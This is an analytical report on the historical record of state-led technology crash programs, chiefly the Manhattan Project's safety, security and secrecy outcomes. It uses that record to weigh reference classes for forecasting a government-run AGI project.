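# How often state-led technology crash programs met their safety, security and secrecy goals, and what that says about AGI projects

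## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

A crash program is an effort to build a new technology quickly. A state directs it or pays for most of it, political leaders set the urgency, and spending rises far above what the field had before. The usual models are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and the Apollo moon landings. Some officials and writers on AI policy now want or expect a crash program for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. In such a project, a government would direct the building of AGI and decide how it is used. Judging by past crash programs, how likely is it that the project would keep people from harm, prevent rivals from stealing the work, and keep secret whatever the government wanted hidden?

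U.S. officials have compared AI programs to past crash programs. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in its *2024 Report to Congress*, urged lawmakers to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to build AGI. The commission advises Congress on the security side of trade with China, and all 12 members voted for the report. A year later President Donald Trump signed the order that launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy effort to speed up science with AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, reported that members of the administration also compared its scale to Apollo's. Genesis aims to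 double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, and is not an AGI project. By October 2026 it consisted of 297 research projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The analogy has spread well beyond Genesis. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, calls the comparison of AI with nuclear weapons "ubiquitous" and cites Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2". Commentators also disagree about outright state control, which Ackerman (2026) supports in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* and the R Street Institute opposes in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

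### The four programs people cite

The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared that Germany might be building an atomic bomb, and it ran from 1942 to 1946 under the Army Corps of Engineers. It cost $2.2 billion in the dollars of the day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). Its scientists tested a working bomb in July 1945, three weeks before the United States dropped the first of two on Japan.

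Apollo ran from 1960 to 1973 and cost $19.4 billion. Congress agreed to fund it in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first human into space. The program's central aim was to land Americans on the Moon and bring them home, which NASA did in July 1969 and five more times by the end of 1972.

The synthetic fuels program was a response to the oil shocks of the 1970s. In June 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to help companies make fuel from coal and shale. Its main tools were price guarantees, purchase agreements and loans, according to *Whither Synfuels* in Resources. The corporation's original budget was $20 billion, according to the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group hostile to the program. EBSCO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation* puts the government's whole planned commitment at $88 billion. Most of that money was never paid out. Oil prices fell, the corporation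 closed in April 1986, and production stayed far below the target.

President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in March 1983. The program was meant to defend the United States against Soviet nuclear missiles with interceptors and beam weapons based partly in space. It had spent about $30 billion without deploying a defense by 1993, when the Clinton administration renamed the program's office and shifted its focus to defending against shorter-range missiles.

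The Congressional Research Service converted the costs of the Manhattan Project, the Apollo program and federal energy research into 2008 dollars. The missile defense figures below are rough conversions to 2008 dollars.

| Program | Total cost (billions of 2008 dollars) | Average per year (billions) | Share of federal spending in the peak year | Share of GDP in the peak year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
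| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | 22 | 4 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–1973 | 98 | 7 | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Federal energy technology research, 1975–1980 | 40 | 7 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Strategic Defense Initiative, 1984–1993 | about 45 | about 4.5 | about 0.3% | under 0.1% |

The energy row is only a stand-in for synthetic fuels, because the table has no clean figure for them alone. It covers federal research on every kind of energy technology, mostly in years before the corporation opened. The comparison between Manhattan and Apollo is more useful. Apollo cost more than four times as much in total, but each took about 0.4 percent of US GDP at its peak.

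Spending 0.4 percent of GDP is a fair marker of what separates a crash program from ordinary big science. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) calculated that this share was about $80 billion a year for the United States when they wrote. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, cost about $475 million a year to build, and the ITER fusion reactor in France was projected to cost just under $2 billion a year. Several countries shared the cost of each. For Levin and Maas, the essential features of a Manhattan-like AGI effort are massive funding and strategic urgency. They do not think it would need a secret laboratory in the desert, because computing work can be spread over many sites and the state could quietly back private companies. Genesis does not obviously meet the funding criterion, because the order that launched it made the whole effort subject to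 congressional appropriations.

Two of the four programs reached their main objective and two failed. To explain such differences, the Congressional Research Service, in assessing whether a "Manhattan Project" for energy made sense, pointed to the goal and the customer. Fear of a German bomb led directly to the goal of building a bomb, and fear of Soviet dominance in space led to the goal of a moon landing. In both programs, the government was going to use the result itself. Energy research had to serve several conflicting aims (a diversity of sources, commercial viability, environmental protection), and private buyers had to want the product at the market price. This explanation fits synthetic fuels well. It fits the Strategic Defense Initiative less well, since that program had a military threat and a single government customer but still produced no working defense, and a clear goal may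 not be enough when something is very hard to build.

### Forecasting from similar cases

We can predict how a project will turn out from its plan or from the results of similar projects. Suppose a couple is having their kitchen redone. The builder's schedule for demolition, wiring, cabinets and tiling adds up to six weeks, but seven of ten neighbors who had their kitchens done in the last few years waited more than ten weeks. The neighbors' experience is usually the better place to start, even though it leaves out nearly everything specific to this kitchen. The schedule includes only the steps and delays the builder thought of, while the neighbors' waits also include unexpected delays, such as a burst pipe or cabinets that arrived in the wrong size.

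The ten kitchens are a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the new one. Seven in ten is a base rate, the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. Psychologists call a forecast from the base rate the outside view, and a forecast from the details of the plan the inside view. A forecaster can use both. A couple should start from what their neighbors reported, but they can reasonably lower the estimate if they know that their builder has already ordered the cabinets.

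Crash programs have a poor record of forecasting from the inside view. The first estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, according to the Congressional Research Service. The project succeeded, but it eventually cost about fifteen times that over a somewhat longer period. The planners of the synthetic fuels program overestimated output. Congress set a target of 500,000 barrels of oil equivalent a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. *Synfuels*, an article in the magazine Resources, reported that at the start of 1983 companies were building only two major plants, one in North Dakota to turn coal into gas and one in Colorado to turn shale into oil, with a combined planned output of 32,000 barrels a day. Both had begun with government help before the Synthetic Fuels Corporation existed. That February, the Congressional Research Service (1983) judged that even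 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987, or 6 to 12 percent of the target, would be a major accomplishment. *The Death of Synfuels*, a later article in Resources, argued that Congress should have made learning the main goal and that a production target "merely distorted the effort".

Another reason to start from past cases is that nobody outside government has a detailed plan for an AGI project on which to base a forecast. The commission spelled out two steps in its recommendation: multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and a top-priority rating for AI supplies under the rules for defense orders. Both are about speed, and neither deals with accidents, theft or disclosure. When Axios asked what the project would involve, commissioner Michael Kuiken said that it would have to run through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had "sort of left that to the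 executive branch" (*U.S.-China Commission Pushes Race to AGI*, 2025).

The weak point of the outside view is the choice of reference class. If the class includes only Manhattan and Apollo, the base rate for reaching the main objective is two out of two. Adding synthetic fuels and the Strategic Defense Initiative lowers it to two out of four. People remember Manhattan and Apollo largely because they worked, so the rule for including programs has to come before anyone looks at the results. A narrow class, such as wartime weapons projects, has cases that are more alike but too few of them to support a rate. A broad class has more cases, but a skeptic can fairly question whether a vaccine drive is comparable to a bomb project.

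### Technical success and the other three goals

When people hold these programs up as models, they nearly always have technical success in mind. The bomb exploded, and the astronauts landed. That is weak evidence about whether an AGI project would meet the other goals a government might have for it, namely safety, security and secrecy.

A safety goal is an aim to protect workers, users, crews or the public from harm by the program or its product. A security goal is an aim to stop rivals from stealing or sabotaging the work. In an AGI project, that would mainly mean guarding the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model. A secrecy goal is an aim to keep the program's existence, purpose or progress from specific outsiders, such as an enemy, an ally, the press or the government's own legislature.

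Security and secrecy are easily confused, but a program can have one as a goal without the other. The White House announced Genesis publicly and the Federal Register printed its aims, but the order establishing it also requires strict vetting of the people who use its computing platform and cybersecurity standards for outside partners. The government accepts that China knows Genesis exists, but wants to keep the data from being stolen.

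The Manhattan Project built its bomb in about three years but fell short on security, secrecy and safety. During that time Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, passed its secrets to Soviet intelligence, including a detailed description of the plutonium bomb weeks before the July 1945 test. The Soviet Union exploded a close copy in August 1949, so the project's security failed against the rival that turned out to matter most. The project kept its secrets from Congress better than from Moscow, which by February 1944 knew a good deal more. That month congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank check while they "remained completely in the dark", according to the Congressional Research Service, which drew on the memoir of the project's head, General Leslie Groves, among other histories. The project also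 failed to keep all its workers safe. Two Los Alamos physicists, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, died of radiation after accidents in August 1945 and May 1946.

Fuchs's spying was a failure of both security and secrecy. Because one failure can defeat more than one goal, estimating the chance that an AGI project is safe, unstolen and secret requires separate estimates of how often past programs met each goal and how much their failures overlapped. Suppose that each of the three goals had been met in half of all past programs. If the same programs tend to fail on everything, the chance of meeting all three could be as high as one in two. If the failures fall on different programs, it could be zero. Multiplying the three rates gives one in eight, which is right only if a failure on one goal has no bearing on the others.

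## Which programs to count, and how to score them

An estimate of how often crash programs met their goals depends on which programs are included and what counts as meeting a goal. Both choices are easy to bias toward a preferred answer. Two earlier counts of historical technologies show how much the selection of cases matters, although researchers made them to forecast who will build AGI, not whether people will be harmed.

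### Counts of who builds a technology

The researcher Bill Anderson-Samways compiled a list of 27.5 important innovations dating from 1886 to 2023, among them the computer and the first synthetic virus. The US government controlled an estimated 7.7 of them, or 28 percent, meaning that it could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying the technology. The 7.7 is not a whole number because several parties developed some of the technologies together.

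The rate of government control depends on which innovations are counted. The government controlled 35 percent of those made during the world wars and the Cold War (5.37 of 15.5), compared with 19 percent at other times (2.33 of 12). It controlled 38 percent of projects that would cost over a billion dollars in today's economy (3 of 8), compared with 24 percent of cheaper ones. The labels are also open to dispute, because they can depend on which stage of development a coder treats as the invention. The airplane counts as private because the Wright brothers did not work for the government, but American manufacturers later built thousands of warplanes to government order.

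In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy a similar question in a three-hour online workshop. Its report, *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, defines advanced AI as a system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times faster. Participants assumed that someone in the United States first develops such a system by the end of 2035, and estimated the probability that a government-led project built and acquired it. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when development started and stopped, and obtained the finished model to use as it saw fit. A presidential power to halt a company's training run would not have been enough.

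The organizers showed participants 35 past American innovations, sorted into five reference classes.

| Reference class | Why advanced AI might belong in it | Government-led share |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | It would have uses across the whole economy | 40% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | It is hard to build, and serious researchers are trying | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | It has both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
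| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of GDP | It may need vast sums of money | 78% |
| Past AI developments | It would come from the same field | 23% |

The plain average of these five shares is 52 percent. The organizers also built a tool that uses a regression to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the chance of government leadership. With the five classes weighted equally, the tool estimated 59 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 21 to 88 percent. People who agree on the classes and the weights can therefore still get different answers if they combine the classes differently.

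The participants' average forecast was 34 percent, with the forecasters averaging 28 percent and the policy experts 40 percent. The average 90 percent interval ran from 11 to 61 percent. Eight of the eleven wrote that the historical data had raised their forecasts, but not by much. Their first forecasts explained about 90 percent of the variation in their final ones, and their intervals were as wide at the end as at the start. Several had reasons specific to AI for staying below the historical rate, such as the government's lack of in-house expertise and the speed at which companies were moving. The base rate did little to settle the participants' disagreement, and it is hard to tell whether they changed their forecasts so little out of good judgment or stubbornness.

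Neither count measures safety, so a government-led project that poisoned its workers would count the same as one that protected them. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) uses data on 11,011 projects to rank 23 project types by cost overrun rather than safety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI policy. It sorts their lessons about secrecy, arms races and treaties by the problem they address, which is useful for finding arguments but does not produce a success rate. There seems to be no published count of how often crash programs met their safety goals. The count of ten programs used here is new and nobody has checked it independently, so a reader who disagrees with a score can change it and see how much the success rate changes.

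### One project, many classes

An AGI project would belong to all five of the workshop's classes. It would be both a megaproject (78 percent) and an AI development (23 percent), and nothing in the data shows which class should matter more. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many classes with different rates, so the forecast depends on which class the forecaster picks.

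Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that this old difficulty affects every account of probability informative enough to guide decisions, not only the theory that a probability is a frequency in some class, which people often blame for it. His partial solution is to treat all probabilities as conditional. An AGI project then has no single probability of being safe, only a probability given that it is a megaproject, or given that it is run in secret, and so on. This removes the puzzle about which number is the true one, but, as Hájek concedes, a government deciding whether to start a project still has to choose which conditional probability to act on.

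Common advice, dating back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This works well for a life insurer, who can look at sixty-year-old smokers with diabetes and still have thousands of cases. But a class of crash programs such as "secret wartime weapons projects run by a democracy" contains two or three programs at most. Recent machine learning work, *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem of choosing a class for someone who makes predictions about a great many individuals at once, but cannot solve it for any one individual. They therefore can't solve it for a government considering an AGI project, which has only one prediction to make.

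The resulting estimates can vary enormously. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) looked at several classes that people have used to think about superhuman AI, including corporations and the effects of human intelligence. The starting probability that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, so quoting a single figure means choosing one way to interpret and combine the classes. A range that wide still rules some things out. For example, most of the classes gave no support to the view that extinction is more likely than not.

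How successful government technology programs look in general also depends on who chose the list. *The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) covers six American programs with commercial aims, not just famous successes: the supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels. In an interview with Anne Michaud (*Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*), Cohen said that only the satellites had produced benefits greater than their costs. She also considered solar cells a technical success, and she called the other four programs failures.

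That makes one success in six, or two in six on a kinder standard, against two in two for Manhattan and Apollo. Cohen counted a program as a failure if the government continued it after early work showed that the technology probably would not pay. Losing money was not enough by itself. Her example was the Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee. By 1975 the assumptions behind it no longer held, since electricity demand was not growing as planners had expected and uranium was not scarce. The government kept trying to build the reactor for another eight years, and cut back on research to pay for it.

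Cohen and Noll's list is also slanted. They wanted to know how politics distorts commercial research, and all six of their programs needed private buyers or at least a commercial payoff. The National Academies' *Government Support for Civilian Technology* has a longer list with better results, including farm research, medical research and computers. Government or military users supported every major American computer project between 1945 and 1955, and an industry grew out of them. But most of the efforts on this list were supported steadily over many years rather than run as crash programs, which may partly explain why they did better.

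A forecaster has to choose a reference class, but can choose one whose shared features plausibly affect the outcome. Haste tends to cut testing short. Political backing can make it hard for an engineer to stop the work, and a sudden increase in funding brings in new people and new hazards faster than anyone can write rules for them. These features are reasons to expect crash programs to differ from ordinary research, particularly in safety. An AGI project would very likely share them.

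### The rule for including a program

A program counts if it meets four conditions. Three come from the definition of a crash program: the state directed or funded it, it was politically urgent, and its spending rose steeply. The fourth is that it aimed to build or produce something that did not yet exist in usable form.

None of the conditions refers to how the program turned out, which gives some protection against favoring successful programs. The protection is limited because anyone applying the rule to the Manhattan Project already knows how it ended.

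The spending condition is deliberately loose. Levin and Maas concede that no sharp line defines a Manhattan-scale AGI effort, and suggest very roughly that it would have 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects. A cutoff at 0.4 percent of GDP, which Manhattan and Apollo reached at their peaks, would be cleaner but would exclude every other American program in the count. Measuring spending against the field's own past includes smaller programs that were under the same pressure. The urgency condition excludes much expensive science. The Human Genome Project, for example, cost about $400 million a year for 13 years, in 2020 dollars, but no president staked national survival on finishing it early.

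Here are the ten programs.

| Program | Period counted | Source of the urgency | Fit with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic bomb | 1942–1946 | Roosevelt, for fear of a German bomb | Clear |
| Soviet atomic bomb | 1945–1949 | Stalin, after Hiroshima | Clear |
| British atomic bomb | 1947–1952 | Attlee and a small group of ministers | Clear |
| Apollo | 1960–1973 | Kennedy, with a deadline at the end of the decade | Clear |
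| Soviet crewed space program | to 1974 | Soviet leaders, to stay ahead of the United States | Clear, though it combines several projects |
| US synthetic fuels | 1980–1986 | Carter and Congress, after the oil shocks | Borderline |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | 1983–1993 | Reagan | Borderline |
| Swine flu vaccination | 1976 | Ford, for fear of a pandemic | Borderline |
| Operation Warp Speed | 2020–2021 | The Trump administration, during COVID-19 | Clear, though companies did most of the work |
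| US naval reactors | from 1948 | The Navy, later with backing from Congress | Borderline |

The synthetic fuels program is a borderline case. Its spending plans were those of a crash program, but the government worked through subsidies and left private companies to decide what to build and how to run it. Ordinary regulators and company managers therefore made most of the safety decisions, which makes the program's record weak evidence about projects that a government runs itself.

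The Strategic Defense Initiative had President Reagan's personal backing and a budget that more than doubled between 1985 and 1987, but it had no deadline. Reagan asked scientists to find out whether a defense against missiles was possible, whereas Kennedy had promised a moon landing by the end of the 1960s. Managers have less reason to skip a test when they have no deadline, and those running the program may have felt less of the pressure that makes crash programs relevant to this report.

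The 1976 vaccination campaign easily meets the urgency criterion but may not meet the one for novelty. Manufacturers made a vaccine against a new strain by methods they had used for years, though the attempt to vaccinate the whole country within months was new.

US naval reactors are the hardest case. The aim was new, since no one had driven a submarine with a nuclear reactor before the first one went to sea in January 1955. But much of the pressure for speed came from a naval officer, Hyman Rickover, who had to win over the Navy before politicians took up the cause. The program also still designs the Navy's reactors, so most of its safety record comes from decades of routine operation after the rush.

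Engineers often cite naval reactors as a model of safety, so including this doubtful case could make the safety record of crash programs look better than it was. The swine flu campaign could skew the count the other way, since people remember it mainly for the harm attributed to the vaccine. The fairest approach is to calculate every rate with and without the borderline programs.

### How to score a goal

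Each program gets one of five scores on each goal: met, partly met, missed, not tested, or no such goal. A program scores "partly met" if it protected only some of the people it meant to protect, or if it limited a harm without preventing it.

A goal counts only if officials set it before the outcome was known, since they could fit a later one to whatever had happened. Kennedy promised in 1961 to land a man on the Moon and return him safely to Earth, so crew safety was part of Apollo's objective from the beginning. Operation Warp Speed promised a "safe, effective vaccine". Other programs recorded their goals as exposure limits or rules about who could enter a building. If a program revised its goals midway, it should be scored against the version in force when the work began. Cost studies show how much the starting point matters. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* measures overruns from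 the final investment decision, and the figures would be significantly higher if measured from an early feasibility study, when estimates are more optimistic.

Under this condition, a program with no safety goal cannot miss one. Thousands of concentration camp prisoners died building Germany's V-2 rockets during the Second World War, and the men in charge did not aim to protect them. Those deaths should be recorded as a catastrophe, but they are weak evidence of how often governments achieve safety when they try. The score "no such goal" keeps such cases out of the success rate, but the report must still show them beside it. Otherwise, readers would not see the programs whose leaders cared least about safety.

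Scoring safety also requires specifying whom the program meant to protect. A bomb project can keep its physicists safe while exposing ranchers to fallout, so a scorer should consider workers, crews, users and the general public separately before giving the program a single score. Harm to the enemy does not count, because a safety goal here covers only harm that the program did not intend, and killing people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki was the purpose of the atomic bombs. The safety scores therefore do not cover the risk that a government would deliberately use AGI against people, which is a real limitation for anyone who fears that most.

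A program's score can depend on when it is judged. Suppose a government develops a fireproof coating for warships and promises that none of its 2,000 plant workers will suffer lasting harm. When the program closes, all of them are healthy and the goal looks met. Ten years later, doctors have found a rare lung disease in 12 of them, when they would expect 2 cases, so "partly met" seems about right. Thirty years later, there are 160 cases where doctors would expect 10, and the program has plainly missed its goal. An official who wrote the program's history in its final year could have praised its safety record in good faith.

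Safety should therefore be scored for as long as the harm takes to appear. For astronauts, this is usually until the end of the last mission. For people who breathed in radioactive dust, it is several decades, and for vaccines, it is the period in which side effects would show up. Security should be scored from the start of the program until the rival gets the technology by its own means, because theft after that gains the rival little. Secrecy should be scored until the government was ready to disclose the secret.

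Security also takes time to score, because good spies leave few traces. Klaus Fuchs did not confess to spying on the Manhattan Project until January 1950, so anyone who scored its security before then would have missed its worst breach.

Scoring also needs to distinguish goals that a program met from goals that were never tested. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examines the Additional Protocols, agreements that give international inspectors more power to look for undeclared nuclear sites. They have had no known major failure in about 25 years, but no country is known to have built or run a secret plant for making nuclear fuel while one was in force, so they are almost untested in this respect. Older agreements without those powers were tested, and inspectors missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. The negotiators had not designed those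 agreements to find such places.

Crash programs that end early create the same ambiguity. If the government in the example had canceled the coating before the plant opened, the plant's workers would have stayed healthy, but the right score would be "not tested", whether one looked after ten years or thirty. Misclassifying such cases distorts the success rate considerably. Suppose that of ten programs, four met a goal, three missed it and three were never tested. The success rate among the seven tested programs is 57 percent. Counting the untested programs as successes raises it to 70 percent, and counting them as failures lowers it to 40 percent.

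### Programs missing from the list

These ten programs are only some of those that fit the rule. Seven are American, two are Soviet and one is British, largely because historians can read those countries' records and have studied them at length. France and China also built atomic bombs under urgent state direction, and the V-2 program would meet all four conditions. The cases are also not fully independent, since the Soviet and British bomb programs both drew on knowledge from the American one.

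Canceled programs leave little behind, so they are easy to leave off a list. From 1946 to 1961 the United States spent about $1 billion trying to build nuclear-powered aircraft, but none ever flew on nuclear power. One objection was that a reactor could fall out of the sky. If governments tend to cancel their most dangerous ideas, a list of only completed programs makes crash programs look less cautious than they are. If governments mostly cancel programs for lack of money or interest, the omission matters less, and many of the missing cases would be scored "not tested" anyway.

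Secret programs distort the record differently for each goal. Programs whose existence stayed secret are missing from any list, so governments look worse at secrecy than they are. There are reasons to think few nuclear weapons programs are missing. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* points out that states want these weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, which both require others to know about them. Of the ten states widely thought to have acquired them, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce it. Governments in Brazil, Iraq and Libya also revealed old programs, to varying degrees, after leaders or incentives changed.

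That argument is much weaker for technologies that are worth more when rivals don't know about them. British engineers built code-breaking machines for Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and the government kept the achievement secret from the public until the 1970s. The effort could reasonably be counted as a crash program, and including it would improve the list's record on secrecy. An AI system that could break into an enemy's networks might give its owner a similar reason to keep it secret.

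Hidden facts mostly make security and safety records look better than they were. An undetected theft looks the same in the archives as no theft. Secretive governments have also concealed deaths, as the Soviet Union did for decades after fatal accidents in its space program. In the security and safety columns, scores of "met" are therefore less certain than scores of "missed", and newly opened archives are more likely to lower a program's scores than to raise them.

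## Accidents, radiation and public harm in the first atomic bomb programs

The managers of the Manhattan Project set safety aims early, which makes the project easier to judge than most. One aim was to reduce "the number and severity of accidents to a minimum", according to the official history by the Manhattan District (1947), the Army unit in charge. Main contractors with 1,000 or more workers had to employ a full-time safety engineer, and a board investigated every fatal accident.

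The other aim was to keep radiation below a "tolerance dose", the amount that doctors thought a body could take every day without lasting injury. The project used 0.1 roentgen a day, which an American advisory committee had proposed for X-ray workers in 1934. A roentgen of gamma rays delivers roughly one rem, so a worker who got the full allowance on 300 days in a year would receive about 30 rem. The current American limit for nuclear workers is 5 rem a year.

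### Accidents at work

Between January 1943 and June 1945, people worked 547.9 million hours for the Manhattan Project outside Los Alamos. The Nuclear Museum counts 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries in that time, or about one death for every 4,400 years of full-time work. The Manhattan District reported that its injury rates were 62 percent below those of private industry.

| Work in 1944 | Disabling injuries per million hours | Deaths per million hours |
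|---|---|---|
| Construction: Manhattan Project | 6.50 | 0.14 |
| Construction: other new military sites | 10.51 | 0.33 |
| Construction: private firms | 27.70 | 0.44 |
| Operations: Manhattan Project | 8.09 | 0.03 |
| Operations: Army Ordnance Department | 6.50 | 0.06 |
| Operations: Army Chemical Warfare Service | 13.80 | 0.08 |
| Operations: all private manufacturing | 18.40 | 0.08 |

The project's safety lead is smaller when compared with other Army work, which is probably the fairest comparison. Ordnance plants had fewer injuries per hour than the project's plants, though more deaths. The favorable figures also come from the project itself, which kept most state labor inspectors and insurers off its sites for secrecy. But the atomic energy program continued to have a lower injury rate than industry as a whole. Physics Today's *AEC's safety record* reports 3.67 injuries per million hours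 for the program in 1951, when the latest rate for all American industry was 9.30.

Haste made the work more dangerous. Men sometimes worked on four levels of a structure at once, and DuPont put up steel at night. The University of Chicago did some of its most important work in a former brewery that had later been a stable. Managers responded with hard hats, covered floor openings and better lighting, and had the money to pay for them all. Safety lines even saved time at one uranium plant, where workers cleaning dust from high beams sped up so much that the contractor could halve the crew.

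Most of the people who died were doing ordinary building work. The Nuclear Museum puts 54 of the 62 deaths among construction employees, and Wellerstein (2015), in *How to die at Los Alamos*, names heavy machinery, ditches and collapsing buildings as the project's most dangerous features. Construction also accounted for 184 of the 321 deaths that *Operational accidents and radiation exposure experience* counts in the American atomic energy program from 1943 to 1975.

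Los Alamos, with about 5 percent of the workforce, kept separate records. The Nuclear Museum lists 24 deaths there, but the list includes a child who drowned in a pond, so it cannot be used to calculate a workplace death rate. It also includes the project's two deaths from acute radiation. On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around a plutonium core to see how close it came to a chain reaction when he dropped one onto it. He died 25 days later. In May 1946, Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold a beryllium shell above the same core when the blade slipped. He died nine days later.

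The accidents that killed Daghlian and Slotin both happened after Japan had announced its surrender, when the results were no longer urgent. Daghlian was working at night with only a guard present, and Slotin was showing colleagues a method that everyone in the room knew to be risky. These habits may have dated from the wartime rush. After Slotin's death, Los Alamos stopped assembling cores by hand and moved the experiments to remote control.

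Plutonium was harder to guard against because nobody knew how much the body could safely hold. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors connected with the project injected it into 18 hospital patients, almost certainly without informed consent, to learn how fast people excrete it and so set a limit for workers. The workers seem to have done fairly well. Los Alamos doctors followed 26 men who had taken in plutonium during the war, and by 1994 seven had died, fewer than half the number expected for American men of their ages. But one of the seven had a rare bone cancer, and a group of 26 is too small to rule out a moderate risk.

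### Fallout from Trinity and waste from Hanford

The public fared worse. The project exploded its first bomb in the Trinity test in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. The project's meteorologist preferred a date later that week, but General Groves wanted a result in time for President Truman's meeting with Stalin at Potsdam. Thunderstorms delayed the test by an hour and a half. After the explosion, the wind carried the radioactive cloud northeast over ranches and villages whose residents had received no warning.

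Doctors had arranged for monitors and trucks in case people had to leave. The monitors found very high readings in a canyon about 20 miles away and later learned that a family lived nearby, but they did not evacuate anyone. Five days after the test, Stafford Warren, the project's chief doctor, told Groves that the dust had been potentially "a very serious hazard" over a band about 90 miles long. He recommended that any later test take place at least 150 miles from where people lived.

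Nobody followed the residents' health at the time, so later researchers had to estimate the doses from old radiation readings and interviews about diet. In 2020 the National Cancer Institute estimated that the fallout had probably caused several hundred cancers in New Mexico over 75 years, mostly of the thyroid, with wide uncertainty. Other researchers have pointed to a rise in infant deaths in the state that summer, but the institute's team did not find that the fallout explained it.

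In 1990, Congress set up compensation for people downwind of the Nevada tests but left out those near Trinity. It extended the program to New Mexico in July 2025, a year after the old law lapsed. People who lived in the state for at least a year between September 1944 and November 1962 and later developed one of the listed cancers can claim $100,000. Claimants do not have to prove that fallout caused their cancer, so the number of claims will not measure how many people Trinity harmed.

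At Hanford, the Washington State site that made the plutonium, haste increased the release of radioactive iodine. Spent reactor fuel contains iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid and loses half its radioactivity every eight days. After 32 days of cooling, one sixteenth of the iodine remains in the fuel, and after 96 days about one part in 4,000 remains. In 1945, to get plutonium quickly, workers dissolved some fuel after little more than a month of cooling, and the stacks had no filters for the iodine gas. Hanford released about 555,000 curies of iodine that year, roughly three quarters of its total iodine releases between 1944 and 1972.

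It is less clear whether that made people ill. A federal study of 3,440 people who had lived near Hanford as children reported in 2002 that thyroid disease was no more common among those with higher estimated radiation doses. The dose estimates were rough enough that the study could have missed a modest effect.

Hanford also left waste that is still being cleaned up. Stainless steel was scarce during the war, so engineers made the acid waste alkaline, which increased its volume but let them store it in cheaper carbon-steel tanks. The site still holds about 55 million gallons in 177 tanks, according to *Hanford Cleanup* (2026), a report by GAO, the auditing agency that works for Congress. The Energy Department now estimates that finishing the cleanup will cost $364 billion to $589 billion, with active work until 2086. The department had already spent $65 billion by April 2025, according to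 Exchange Monitor's *DOE report says Hanford cleanup costs $72 billion above 2022 estimate*.

Even the lower figure is several times the cost of the whole Manhattan Project after inflation. Most of it should not count against the crash program, though, because Hanford kept making plutonium until the late 1980s. The wartime managers are responsible for putting off waste disposal, but their successors had four decades to change that. The cleanup has also made workers sick. Washington State passed a law in 2018 to help them, and the Energy Department has since spent nearly $12 million fighting their claims, according to OPB's *Nuclear weapons waste made workers sick* (2026).

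### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested to J. Robert Oppenheimer's group in Berkeley that a bomb might heat the air enough to make the nitrogen nuclei in it fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction would spread around the world. Hans Bethe, who later led the theory division at Los Alamos, judged this very unlikely. Oppenheimer took it seriously enough to cross half the country by train to consult Arthur Compton, who headed the plutonium work in Chicago. This episode is the closest these records come to showing a check on a risk to everyone alive.

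Air can burn this way only if fusion heats it faster than it cools. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, the most favorable reaction makes a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus and releases 17.7 million electron volts (MeV). The fast nuclei share that energy with their neighbors and also with the electrons around them. Hot electrons give off X-rays, and because air is transparent to X-rays, the energy leaves the hot region. As Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain, the calculation therefore compares two rates:

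safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

A fire can spread only if the safety factor falls below 1. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full calculation in a secret report in August 1946, using assumptions that exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse about as often as their size would allow, although electric repulsion between nuclei prevents most fusions at lower energies. Even so, energy losses always exceeded gains. The safety factor fell as the air got hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 at a temperature just above 10 MeV.

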